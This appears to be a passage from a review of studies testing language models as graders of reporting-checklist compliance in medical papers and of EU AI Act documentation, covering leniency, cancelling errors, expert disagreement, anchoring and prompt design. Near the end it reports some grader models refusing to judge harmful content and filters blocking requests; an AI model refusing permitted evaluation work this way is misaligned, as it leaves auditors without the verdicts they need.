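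The PRIOR scores were much closer to the experts', and ChatGPT's average was the closest. Forero and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT performed similarly to human experts. But it was the least accurate model on individual criteria, and DeepSeek, whose average was furthest from the experts', was the most accurate.

ChatGPT's average total looked better than DeepSeek's only because more of its errors cancelled out. ChatGPT got about 15 of an overview's 46 criteria wrong, yet its total was only about three points too high. If every error had been worth a full point, ChatGPT would have given nine undeserved points and withheld six deserved ones, while DeepSeek would have given nine and withheld three. These counts are approximate because some errors were worth half a point. The two models were about equally generous, but ChatGPT overlooked more of what the authors had reported, which lowered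 its total.

An average can therefore be nearly right even when a third of the verdicts behind it are wrong. Such an average may be good enough for estimating how well a whole field reports its work, provided the errors keep cancelling in the same way, but it is useless to an author who wants to know what a paper is missing. Even ChatGPT's totals for single overviews were unreliable, with about 95% expected to fall between 10 points below and 22 points above the experts' scores.

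The statistical test also does not support the claim of similar performance. The difference between ChatGPT's average score and the experts' was not significant (p = 0.27), but with only 20 overviews the test could easily miss a real difference of several points. The best model also depends on the purpose. ChatGPT came closest to the experts on average score, and DeepSeek came closest on individual criteria. For ranking papers, correlation with the experts' scores matters most, and Qwen had the highest, at 0.75.

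### Strict in one study, lenient in the next

Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025) tested newer models in *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* and reported error rates for both met and unmet criteria. Ten models were between 71% and 83% accurate on ten emergency medicine reviews, but they made different kinds of errors. GPT-4o correctly marked 97% of the criteria that a review met but only 34% of those that it failed. For GPT-5, the figures were 77% and 86%. Accuracy fell from about 79% to 45% when the prompt did not include the checklist.

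The researchers then added GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in November 2025, and tested all twelve models on ten rehabilitation reviews. The new models were right 80% and 81% of the time, slightly below the 83% for Grok-4 Fast, a small, cheap model. With so few reviews, these differences could be due to chance. No comparison with experts in this section includes a newer model.

Kataoka and colleagues also ran one model, Qwen3-Max, on 120 rehabilitation reviews. Its sensitivity was 95.1% and its specificity 49.3%. The reviews met 63% of the criteria, but at those rates the model would give them a score of about 79%.

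The 49% specificity averages very different results across criteria. Qwen3-Max passed all 92 reviews that didn't adequately describe their methods for tabulating or displaying results, and all 75 that failed a criterion on defining the variables collected. But it correctly failed 75 of the 77 reviews that didn't report how certain their evidence was. A likely reason is that every review contains something about its variables and tables, so the grader has to judge whether the description is adequate, whereas a review that never assessed certainty usually has nothing on the subject.

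An auditor can't assume that a model which is lenient in one study will be lenient elsewhere. GPT-4o took part in three of these comparisons:

| Study | Checklist | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivasan and colleagues | CONSORT | 75% | about 86% |
| Kataoka and colleagues | PRISMA | 97% | 34% |
| Di Girolamo and colleagues | CONSORT | 66% | 61% |

The first specificity is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. The last row comes from *Pragmatic Assessment of Different AI Large Language Models* (Di Girolamo, Meursinge Reynders and Di Girolamo, 2025), which tested three chatbots on 50 trial manuscripts as submitted to The BMJ. Its figures imply that about 15% of the items counted as "positive". In papers that a leading journal went on to publish, these must be the missing items, so the table swaps the study's sensitivity and specificity to match the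 definitions used here. The studies used different prompts, model versions and papers, and any of these differences could explain the contrast.

Two other chatbots in the BMJ test were both about 93% accurate on the items they decided, but they made very different errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 98% of the missing items and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 56%. Claude gave no decision on 20% of the items, and Gemini gave none on 12%. Counting undecided items as failures, Gemini was right on 82% of all items, Claude on 74% and ChatGPT on 63%. Gemini's detection rate for missing items is the highest in any of these studies, but it was measured against a single expert's labels. A month later, Forero and colleagues found that the same model overrated PRISMA reviews by 23 points.

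Most models did worst at noticing omissions. He and colleagues tested 16 models on their 150 trials, with three possible verdicts: compliant, non-compliant and not applicable. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached an F1 of 0.89 for compliant items, but no model exceeded 0.39 for non-compliant ones. The highest kappa was 0.28. Some of the study's overall averages are mathematically inconsistent with each other, so the results for each category are a better guide. The output format also favoured leniency, because the models listed only the faults they found and any item they left out counted as compliant.

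The models made some of these errors by confusing related subjects. CONSORT has separate items for how researchers generated the random sequence and how they concealed it from the staff enrolling patients. Concealment prevents staff from steering particular patients into one group. The models often cited a passage about generating the sequence as evidence of concealment.

The same weakness appeared with images. *GPT for RCTs?* (Wrightson, Blazey and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo on reports of sports medicine trials. The model answered nine questions about the text with 90% accuracy. A version that could read images recognised every diagram of how patients moved through a trial, but was only 57% accurate at identifying when details were missing from one. The confidence interval, 39% to 73%, includes the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

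### Events that never happened

Several CONSORT criteria are about events that most trials never experience. Item 3b covers changes to the methods after the trial began, item 6b changes to the outcomes, item 7b interim analyses and stopping rules, and item 14b why the trial ended or stopped. Most articles don't mention these events at all, and researchers disagree about what verdict such an article deserves:

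- Srinivasan and colleagues considered the criterion not applicable if the event had not occurred. GPT-4o-mini kept answering "not met", so they dropped all four items from the audit. They acknowledge that this probably inflates the model's overall performance.
- He and colleagues took the opposite view, that an article fails the criterion unless it addresses the matter. Their models tended to answer "not applicable", which counted as an error.
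- Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, gave zero points for both "not applicable" and "not met".
- Jiang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM*, recorded "no text to assess" when an article contained nothing about stopping early, which was the case for 87% of their trial reports.

GPT-4o-mini's "not met" answers would have been correct under He and colleagues' rule, and the "not applicable" answers from He and colleagues' models would have been correct under Srinivasan and colleagues' rule. Much of the measured error on these criteria therefore comes from a rule that the grader either didn't receive or didn't follow.

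The choice of rule also changes a paper's score. Suppose a trial report meets 30 of the other 33 CONSORT criteria and has no information on these four. It scores 30 out of 33, or 91%, if the four don't count, but 30 out of 37, or 81%, if missing information counts as a failure.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose asking the grader first whether the event occurred and only then whether the article reports it. This would help when the article mentions the event. But if researchers changed their main outcome partway through the trial and didn't report the change, their article could read exactly like one from a trial with no changes. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs the trial's protocol or its entry in a public registry.

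If a paper doesn't mention any changes, marking the item "not applicable" lets any concealed change pass, while marking it "not met" penalises researchers who had nothing to report. An auditor who can't consult other records can at least avoid the ambiguity by using a rubric that requires an explicit statement, such as "we made no changes to the outcomes".

PRISMA has a similar criterion, on amendments to a review's protocol. The experts marked it as met in 58 of Kataoka and colleagues' 120 reviews, but Qwen3-Max agreed in only 8 of those 58. The experts may have given credit to reviews that had nothing to amend.

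### Disagreement among models and among experts

Tsybulnik and colleagues had three models score the same 20 trials from immunology journals. The average score was 80.8% from GPT-4o, 64.4% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. For individual criteria, the weighted kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. Scores matched almost completely on whether an article explained its scientific background. They differed most on item 14b, where the highest and lowest average scores were 0.70 points apart on a 0-to-1 scale.

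No expert scored these trials, so the results can't show which model was right. But the choice of model can determine whether a paper passes. With a pass mark of 90%, GPT-4o passed five of the 20 papers and the other two models passed none. The scoring rule contributed to this, because a trial with four criteria judged not applicable could score at most 33 out of 37, or 89%.

Experts' labels vary too. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic in April 2024 on CONSORT-AI, which adds 11 criteria for trials of AI systems. They used 41 trials that an earlier review had assessed, and then labelled the trials again themselves. The best model, a version of GPT-4, agreed with the earlier labels on 86.5% of criteria but with the new ones on only 81.6%. This five-point difference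 is almost as large as the six-point gap between it and the second-best model. The kappa between the two sets of human labels was 0.65.

High agreement can also be easy to achieve when most trials get the same label. The earlier review, *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, found that 38 of the 41 trials failed the criterion on handling poor-quality input data. A grader that always answered "not met" would have matched 93% of those labels. Luo and colleagues list four criteria on which the six models averaged more than 80% agreement, and the criterion on poor-quality data isn't among them.

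To tell whether a grader is as good as an expert, researchers need to compare its agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other on the same papers. Jiang and colleagues did this on a small scale. They split 83 items from CONSORT and a related checklist for trial protocols into 119 narrower questions. For example, they asked separately about a drug's dose, its frequency and the length of treatment, because a paper may report only one of these. Experts answered from the relevant sentences of each article, without seeing the model's verdicts.

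GPT-5, run in February 2026, reached an F1 of 0.82 and a specificity of 89%. On six articles that two experts had labelled independently, the experts' agreement with each other was 0.84 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance like kappa but is more stable when most answers fall into one category. The model's agreement with their final answers was 0.68. It rose to 0.76 when the model received sentences that experts had selected instead of those that software had found, so about half of the gap between the model and the experts came from the search for evidence.

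This comparison may still make both the experts and the model look more reliable than they are. Two experts who receive the same preselected sentences can't disagree about where to look. A program also filled in 49% of the reference answers, mostly because earlier annotators had found no relevant text. The grading software filled in its own answers the same way when its search found nothing. Much of the measured agreement is therefore about whether an article mentions a subject at all, which is the easier part of the task.

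### Pairing a person with a model

Graders that are less accurate than experts can still reduce the experts' work. In *Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools*, Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues (2024) tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 112 systematic reviews from paediatric surgery. Two surgeons had rated the reviews independently against an older version of PRISMA and then agreed on final answers. Each surgeon's own ratings matched the final answers about 90% of the time, while the models' ratings matched the final answers only 63% to 70% of the time.

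Woelfle and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if a model had checked the first surgeon's ratings. Whenever the two agreed, their answer would stand, and a second person would decide the rest. Depending on the model, the agreed answers were right 89% to 96% of the time, and 25% to 41% of the ratings went to the second person.

The first surgeon and the best model, Claude 2, agreed on 1,970 of 3,024 ratings, and 87 of those were wrong. The surgeon alone had been wrong on 338. If a second reader had judged only the 1,054 ratings where the surgeon and the model disagreed, that reader would have seen 251 of the surgeon's 338 errors, even though the model was right only 70% of the time. Checking the disagreements would have covered most of the errors because the surgeon and the model tended to make different mistakes.

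Agreement among models was a weaker safeguard. When Woelfle and colleagues combined nine sets of ratings from the five models, all nine sets agreed only 26% of the time. The unanimous ratings were correct 88% of the time, slightly less often than those of one surgeon working alone.

The benefit of pairing is probably smaller in practice. The first surgeon helped decide the final answers, so that surgeon's ratings look more accurate than they would against independent labels. The surgeon also rated every review without seeing a model's output. A reader who sees the model's verdict first may adopt its mistakes, and agreement between the reader and the model would then be much weaker evidence that the answer is right. The second reader may also save less than two-thirds of the time, because judging even a few criteria can require reading most of the paper.

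## Agreement with experts on AI compliance documents

Researchers have far less material for testing graders on legal compliance than on medical reporting, because companies rarely publish the technical files that the AI Act requires and few lawyers know the Act well. The most detailed test, Marino and colleagues' AIReg-Bench dataset, therefore uses documents that a language model wrote.

### How the test documents came about

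AIReg-Bench covers eight high-risk uses of AI, such as exam proctoring, hiring and emergency dispatch. It also covers five articles of the Act: Article 9 (risk management), Article 10 (data), Article 12 (record-keeping), Article 14 (human oversight) and Article 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity). GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, produced the 120 excerpts in three steps:

1. It invented an AI system, with a name, a purpose and a provider.
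2. It read one article of the Act and wrote a "compliance profile", which stated whether and how the system should breach that article. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.
3. It wrote the provider's documentation for that system, presenting the facts in the profile without commenting on whether they were lawful.

One profile was about SafeRoute, a fictional system that predicts traffic hazards. Its training data came mostly from affluent city districts, so it underestimated the danger elsewhere. According to the finished excerpt, outlying areas had about 35% of the road network but less than 12% of the incident reports, and attempts to correct the imbalance had only partly worked.

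Two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student rated the excerpts. Three of them scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). They could search the web but not use language models. SafeRoute received 2, 3 and 3.

Marino and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of raters and with scales:

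alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and an alpha of 0 means that two ratings of the same excerpt differ as much as two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. The experts reached 0.651, which the researchers consider moderate and too low for strong conclusions.

Two ratings drawn at random from the published set have an average squared gap of 4.36. If alpha was based on squared gaps, two experts rating the same excerpt had an average squared gap of about 1.52, so their ratings typically differed by roughly 1.2 points on a five-point scale.

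Two experts caused much of the disagreement. One scored 0.92 points low on average and the other 0.60 points high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786, but the researchers kept both experts' ratings because they did not want to drop people after seeing the results.

### Ten models against the median expert

The reference label for each excerpt was the median of its three scores. The models received the same system description, article and excerpt as the experts, but had no web access.

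| Model | Weighted kappa | Leniency | Mean absolute error | Scored above experts | Scored below experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.23 | 0.46 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.07 | 0.45 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.24 | 0.48 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.46 | 0.56 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.15 | 0.60 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.49 | 0.59 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
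| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | −0.19 | 0.66 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.26 | 0.69 | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.74 | 0.78 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly the median score for 60% of the excerpts and differed from it by more than one point on only 7 of the 120. Leniency depended on the model, as it did on the medical checklists. Five models gave higher average scores than the experts, and five gave lower ones.

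The most lenient model, o3 mini, would have been a poor auditor. Marino and colleagues also counted scores of 4 and 5 as compliant and the rest as non-compliant, and on this measure o3 mini had an F1 of 0.736. Because it almost never scored below the experts, it must have passed nearly all the compliant excerpts. Its F1 then implies a precision of about 59%, which means that the median expert would not have passed about four in ten of the excerpts that o3 mini passed.

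Telling a lenient model to be stricter can reduce its leniency but also its agreement with experts. Changing "rigorous but fair" to "harsh but fair" in the standard prompt lowered GPT-4o's leniency from 0.46 to 0.13, but its kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.722 and its mean absolute error rose from 0.56 to 0.64.

Splitting the mean absolute error into overscoring and underscoring shows why. With the standard prompt, overscoring contributed 0.51 points per excerpt and underscoring contributed 0.05. With the harsh prompt, the contributions were 0.38 and 0.26. The harsh prompt removed more deserved points than undeserved ones, so the two kinds of error partly cancelled out in the average score.

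Legal specialisation did not help either. Two open models with extra training on legal texts, Saul-54B and Saul-7B, had kappas of 0.596 and 0.183, both below that of the weakest general model, though the two models are also fairly small. In a related study, *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) put 110 open-ended questions about the AI Act to three general assistants and five purpose-built ones, and found that specialist development did not guarantee better answers. Access to the law mattered more in AIReg-Bench, where GPT-4o's kappa dropped to 0.654 without the text of the article.

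Two lenient models, GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini, agreed more with each other (kappa of 0.92) than with the experts (0.78 and 0.73), another sign that graders share errors.

### What the benchmark leaves untested

Gemini 2.5 Pro's kappa of 0.863 is higher than the experts' alpha of 0.651, but this doesn't show that the model judges better than a lawyer, because the two are different statistics and measure different comparisons. The alpha measures agreement among individual experts, while the kappa measures the model's agreement with the experts' median, which evens out individual quirks.

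A fairer test leaves out one expert at a time and compares how close the model and that expert each come to the other experts' scores. Marino and colleagues ran it on 60 excerpts with three experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an adequate substitute for all three, GPT-5 and Grok 4 for two, and the other seven models for none. So the best model looks comparable to one of these experts on these excerpts, but three people are a small sample for generalizing to lawyers.

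The median also doesn't show which questions the experts disagreed on. The credit-scoring system that received 1, 5 and 5 has a median of 5, so a grader that answers 5 gets full marks even though one expert thought compliance very unlikely. A grader that answers 3 and explains that the point is debatable is two points off. An auditor would probably prefer the second grader, especially before courts have interpreted the Act.

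A more serious limit is that the model-written excerpts are unusually candid. The prompt for planting breaches ruled out "lies or missing details" because the researchers wanted the fault to be in the system, not in its documentation. SafeRoute's provider, for example, discloses the figures that show its data is unrepresentative. A real company with the same problem might leave them out or write that its data "covers a diverse range of urban areas".

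AIReg-Bench thus tests whether a grader can judge practices that a company openly describes. It provides little evidence on whether the grader would notice omissions, which is where most models were weakest on the medical checklists. A grader could therefore score well on the benchmark and still perform poorly on evasive documents.

The excerpts are also tidier than real files. Each addresses a single article, and one expert noted that SafeRoute's excerpt was easier to assess because its headings followed the legislation closely. A grader never has to search a long file, work out which articles apply, or notice when the section on data contradicts the section on accuracy. Compliance professionals told Marino and colleagues that real assessments are long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators.

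The experts mostly found the excerpts realistic, with a median plausibility score of 4 out of 5, but 23% of the ratings were 3 or lower. One expert gave SafeRoute a 2 because the excerpt gave figures for the bias but not for the effect of the countermeasures. Real documents often report selectively in this way, so how realistic an excerpt seems is a matter of opinion.

The labels reflect the law as of September 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and is still preparing the technical standards that will specify its requirements, so some labels may no longer be correct.

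### Model cards against five policies

In *PASTA*, Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) built and tested a tool for small teams without lawyers. The developer fills in a model card with 23 sections, most under 60 words. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, then compares the sections with the articles of five policies: the AI Act, the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR), California's privacy act (CCPA), Colorado's AI act and a Canadian AI bill. A filter skips pairs of sections and articles that have little to do with each other, and the model scores the rest from 0 (no violation) to 5 (clear violation). Checking a card against all five policies takes under two minutes and costs about $3.

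The expert labels cover only two of the five policies. Three lawyers, each with six to ten years of practice, independently rated 324 pairs drawn from 18 model-card sections and 18 articles of the AI Act and the CCPA. They gave each pair a violation score and a relevance score, which measures how much the section matters for judging compliance with the article. The reference label was again the median.

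| Measure | Violation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the experts | 0.626 | 0.761 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Scores within one point of the experts | 94.1% | 87.4% |

Rank correlation measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the pairs, with 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relationship. PASTA did better on relevance than on violations by that measure, but worse by the other two, probably because most pairs involved little or no violation. A grader that always answered 0 would be within one point whenever the experts gave 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues don't report how such a grader would have scored, so the 94.1% is hard to interpret.

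PASTA tended to give severe violations lower scores than the experts did. In an audit, this is leniency in the cases that matter most. Yang and colleagues see the pattern as caution and call it "conservative".

The choice of sections may also have made PASTA look better than it is. The researchers picked the six model-card sections to which PASTA had given the highest average violation scores. This ensured that the experts had some violations to rate, but it made the test less likely to include sections where PASTA had overlooked violations.

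Unlike AIReg-Bench, PASTA penalises missing information, but it scores unclear writing and unlawful conduct on the same scale. Scores of 1 and 2 are for ambiguous or incomplete text, 3 for a possible risk, and 4 and 5 for probable and clear violations. In one sample output, the system name "Crop Health Monitor" received a 3 because it might suggest real-time monitoring that the system did not offer. An auditor would have to read the explanation to learn whether a 3 meant that the text needed clarifying or that the system needed changing.

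### When experts see the grader's verdict

Yang and colleagues write that PASTA "increases expert agreement". They added PASTA to the calculation as a fourth rater, and the intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency among raters, rose from 0.594 to 0.625 for violations. The lawyers rated the pairs without seeing PASTA's output and did not revise their scores, so their agreement with one another did not change.

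The meaning of the rise depends on which version of the statistic was used, and the paper doesn't specify this. One version measures the reliability of the panel's average, which normally improves with each competent rater because an average of four ratings is steadier than an average of three. A fourth rater as consistent as the lawyers would have raised it to 0.66, so on this version PASTA agreed with the panel less than another such lawyer would have. The other version measures the reliability of a single rater, and on that version PASTA agreed with the lawyers slightly more than they agreed with each other. Neither version measures whether seeing PASTA's output would improve a lawyer's judgement.

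Showing experts a grader's verdicts first could make their judgments less accurate, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see (anchoring). Suppose two experts judge yes-or-no criteria independently and are each right 80% of the time, while a grader is right 70% of the time. If both experts see the grader's verdicts first, adopt them in a random half of cases, and judge the rest as before, each expert's accuracy falls to 75%.

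| | Experts work alone | Experts see the verdicts first |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert is right | 80% | 75% |
| The two experts agree with each other | 68% | 73% |
| Each expert agrees with the grader | 62% | 81% |

Both agreement figures rise while the experts become less accurate. The grader's apparent agreement with experts rises by 19 points although the grader hasn't changed. Researchers who reported only agreement would count this as a success.

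Better judgement can produce the same pattern, for instance when a grader quotes a passage that both experts had missed. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show experts a mix of correct and deliberately incorrect verdicts on documents with known answers. Experts who use the verdicts well will accept only the correct ones, while anchored experts will move towards both kinds.

The experimental evidence of anchoring comes from people without specialist training. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a language model's suggestions influenced crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous labelling task, and left open whether domain experts would resist better. Lawyers know more than crowdworkers, but compliance questions are often ambiguous too, so lawyers may also be influenced.

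The simplest protection is to have experts record their own answers before they see the grader's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling personal attributes in multilingual text, showed annotators the model's output only after their initial judgement. The output still revealed examples that the annotators had overlooked. An auditor can get the same benefit by keeping both the first and revised answers, and using only the first to measure the grader's accuracy.

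### Newer models and real documents

No one seems to have published a rerun of AIReg-Bench with models from 2026, or a test that compares a language-model grader with experts on real AI Act compliance files. A few studies come close, but each has a different gap.

The most recent study had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the leading models of late 2026, grade requirements instead of documents. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that reads a system's public documentation and lists what the EU AI Act requires of that system. The study ran the tool on two open-source systems, one that ranks job applicants and one that analyses medical scans. Five experts in AI ethics rated 37 of the resulting requirements, and Claude rated the same ones under the same guidelines.

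| Question | Claude matched the experts' majority | A grader that always approves |
|---|---|---|
| Is the requirement correct? | 37 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Is it complete? | 37 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Is it clear? | 31 of 37 | 35 of 37 |
| Is it specific to this system? | 30 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

Claude never did better than a grader that approves everything, and on two questions it did worse. The experts rejected so few requirements that the test could hardly have shown whether Claude can spot a bad one. The experts were not lawyers, and they had the tool's output in front of them when they rated it. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the output may have raised the experts' scores.

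Claude may have judged specificity better than the table indicates. It marked seven requirements as not specific, including all six that at least one expert had marked the same way. Most of those six still counted as errors because the experts' majority judgment was taken as correct. However, Claude marked as clear both requirements that the majority found unclear, which were about 300 and 350 words long.

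Real documentation can also be thin, as it was for these two systems. The tool looked for 44 facts that help determine a system's risk level and could not find 38 of them for one system and 39 for the other. Three of the five experts considered the medical system high-risk, one thought the Act prohibited it, and one could not tell. AIReg-Bench avoids this difficulty by supplying detailed documents for systems its authors have already classified as high-risk.

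Graders have been tested on real published documents under a different law, an EU regulation that requires online platforms to explain how they rank search results and offers. *An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation* (Sovrano, Lognoul and Bacchelli, 2023) compared three legal experts with two early versions of ChatGPT on the documentation of Amazon, Bing, Booking, Google, Tripadvisor and Yahoo. GPT-3.5 matched the experts' majority on 63.9% of the questions and GPT-4 on 53.7%, while random answers matched on 54.6%.

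Even GPT-3.5 did little better than always answering "no". Always answering "yes" would have matched the experts 39.8% of the time, which implies 60.2% for always answering "no". GPT-4 did worst on Booking, where the experts answered "no" to 16 of 17 questions and GPT-4 agreed with them on only five. GPT-3.5 did worst on Google, whose explanations were spread over 52 documents. Both models are long obsolete, and current ones would almost certainly do better. But AIReg-Bench lacks scattered and inadequate documentation, so its scores don't measure how much better current models would do on it.

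Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying software compliance*, studied documents closer to an AI Act file. They assembled draft documentation for a credit approval system and a medical expenses system from IBM's public materials, and wrote a checklist of 65 questions based on a draft of the Act. Each initial draft lacked about half of the required information. Three legal experts then assessed versions that the researchers had refined with automated tools. The experts' judgements only partly matched those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues, a grader that always answered "yes" would have scored very well here too, which makes the results hard to interpret.

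Companies can run tests that outside researchers can't. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes an executable compliance pipeline that its developers compared with manual audits by lawyers and engineers at two businesses. They report that the pipeline reproduced the auditors' findings with much less labour, and that the failures were not visible in the businesses' existing documentation, such as model cards. If so, a grader that read only those documents would have had little chance of finding them.

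## Experiments on how the grader is built

Two studies may report different accuracy because they used different documents, experts, models or prompts. The experiments in this section mostly keep the material fixed and change the grader, so they show how much an auditor can gain by building the grader differently.

### One rubric or many questions

Dev and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of turning a scoring guide into a grader:

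1. Single rubric: the model receives the whole guide and the text, and gives one score.
2. One item at a time: the model answers yes or no to each item on a checklist in a separate request, and the points are added up.
3. Decomposition: a second model breaks a general guide into criteria and sub-criteria, and a program gives each one a weight.
4. Rewritten rubric: a model expands the guide with an expert persona, decision rules and examples.
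5. Automatic optimisation: a program tries many versions of the prompt and keeps the one with the smallest error on practice texts.

Experts had already scored the material, which came from four datasets: 235 school essays, several hundred chatbot replies to harmful requests, 48 answers to biology questions, and 70 transcripts of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier. The graders were five models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, a "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku). The table shows the average of their published errors, as a percentage of the scoring scale.

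| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 12.9 | 11.9 | 16.8 | 5.8 |
| One item at a time | – | – | 14.6 | 9.2 |
| Decomposition | 15.6 | 25.7 | – | – |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.5 | 45.4 | 18.2 | 11.7 |
| Automatic optimisation | 25.8 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 19.0 |

The single rubric had the smallest average error on three of the four datasets. Decomposition and automatic optimisation both had larger average errors than the single rubric wherever the researchers tried them.

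The study's headline figure is that a single rubric cut error by 9 to 25 percentage points. This measures the benefit of a better model, because the baselines were weaker models given the same rubric. On harmful requests, for example, the error fell from 35% of the scale with Prometheus 1, an older open model trained specially for grading, to 10% with GPT-4.1. The table, by contrast, compares the methods.

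Decomposition and automatic optimisation probably did worse because of their practice texts. GPT-4.1 wrote each one to match a target score, and the researchers kept it only if another model, o4-mini, gave it the same score. This filter tends to remove borderline cases. With GPT-4.1 mini as the grader, decomposition had an error of about 9% on practice essays but 14% on real ones. On the DNA transcripts, four of the five models had exactly the same error after optimisation, which suggests that the new prompt led them all to give the same scores. An auditor who tunes a prompt on invented documents could have the same problem.

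Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with human graders. Its error was 3 percentage points lower than that of three administrative assistants on the essays, and 1.5 points lower than that of three research assistants on the biology answers. Only the first difference was statistically significant. Grading 47 essays cost $0.19 with the model and $300 with a person. The pilot was small, and none of the six people was a subject expert, so it doesn't show that a model can replace one.

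### Asking about one criterion at a time

Many document graders handle each criterion separately, as Srinivasan and colleagues' audit of clinical trials did. The RAND results are only weak evidence against this practice.

Decomposition did badly, but in that method the model has to invent the parts of an overall judgement, such as how good an essay is. An audit rubric usually starts as a list of separate requirements, so the second method is closer to auditing. Its results were mixed. On the biology answers, it reduced the error of all three smaller models, most for Claude 3.5 Haiku (from 26% to 16%), but slightly raised the error of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. With only 48 answers, these differences could be due to chance. On the DNA transcripts, the single rubric did better than the second method for all five models.

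The choice of model also mattered less on the biology answers when the grader graded one item at a time. The five models' errors ranged from 14% to 16%, compared with 12% to 26% with the single rubric. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to handle many criteria in one prompt. If so, the stronger models of late 2026 may gain little from separate questions, but the study tested none of them.

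The study measured only the error in the total score. Wrong verdicts on single criteria can cancel out in that total, as many of ChatGPT's did on the medical overviews. The item-by-item method became more accurate on longer checklists, but this finding is hard to interpret because mistakes have more chance to cancel out over 20 items than over three.

Audit documents also differ from essays and biology answers. A reader can judge an essay as a whole, but the evidence for one criterion may be in a single sentence of a long system card. A grader given 40 criteria at once has to look for 40 things. Asking about each criterion separately avoids this, but the model then has to process the document 40 times unless software selects the passages first. The best way to choose is to try both methods on the same expert-labelled documents and compare the verdicts criterion by criterion.

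### Choosing a model and a prompt

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 general-purpose models with five prompts. The tasks resembled checking a single criterion: the grader answered a yes-or-no question, such as whether a chatbot's answer contained personal information. One person labelled all 534 items, and about half of the labels were positive.

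The researchers eliminated the weaker models and prompts in stages. Of the models with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), only one remained. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.96 when prompted to reason step by step. Because the labels were balanced, a grader that always answered "yes" would have scored only about 0.67, so a high F1 means more here than on documents that meet most criteria. The 0.96 still slightly overstates GPT-4o's performance, because it is the highest score among 36 combinations of model and prompt, and nobody tested that combination on new items.

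The best prompt depended on the model, so an auditor who changes models should test the prompts again. Step-by-step reasoning helped most models with at least 32 billion parameters, while most smaller ones did better with simpler instructions. Asking for the verdict before the explanation slightly lowered accuracy on average, which supports Roucher's advice to ask for the reasoning first. A prompt can also change a grader's leniency without improving its agreement with experts, as the "harsh" prompt did in the AI Act experiment.

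Asking a model to check its own work rarely helped. Biskupski and Kleber showed each of six models its own first verdict and explanation and asked it to correct any errors. Accuracy fell for nearly every combination of model and prompt, with a small loss for GPT-4o (0.01 in F1) and the largest losses for two small models.

When given the same request five times, each of the 12 models in the final stage gave the same verdict at least 95.5% of the time. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 9B were more consistent than GPT-4o but less accurate, so an auditor can't rely on consistency to find the most accurate grader.

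Llama 3.3 sometimes refused to judge harmful content, and content filters blocked so many requests that the researchers dropped three OpenAI reasoning models. An auditor could have the same problem, because system cards often discuss biological weapons and cyberattacks. A refusal should be recorded as a missing verdict, since recording it as "not met" would penalise the company for the grader's failure.

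These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. The need to test the model and the prompt together is more likely to last.

### Reading a transcript whole or in pieces

A difference that seems to come from the model can have another cause. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, Challen and Zilles (2026) built an exam in which students chat with an AI interviewer while a hidden grader, GPT-5.2, updates its verdicts after every message. Students earn full credit only for points they raise without specific prompting.

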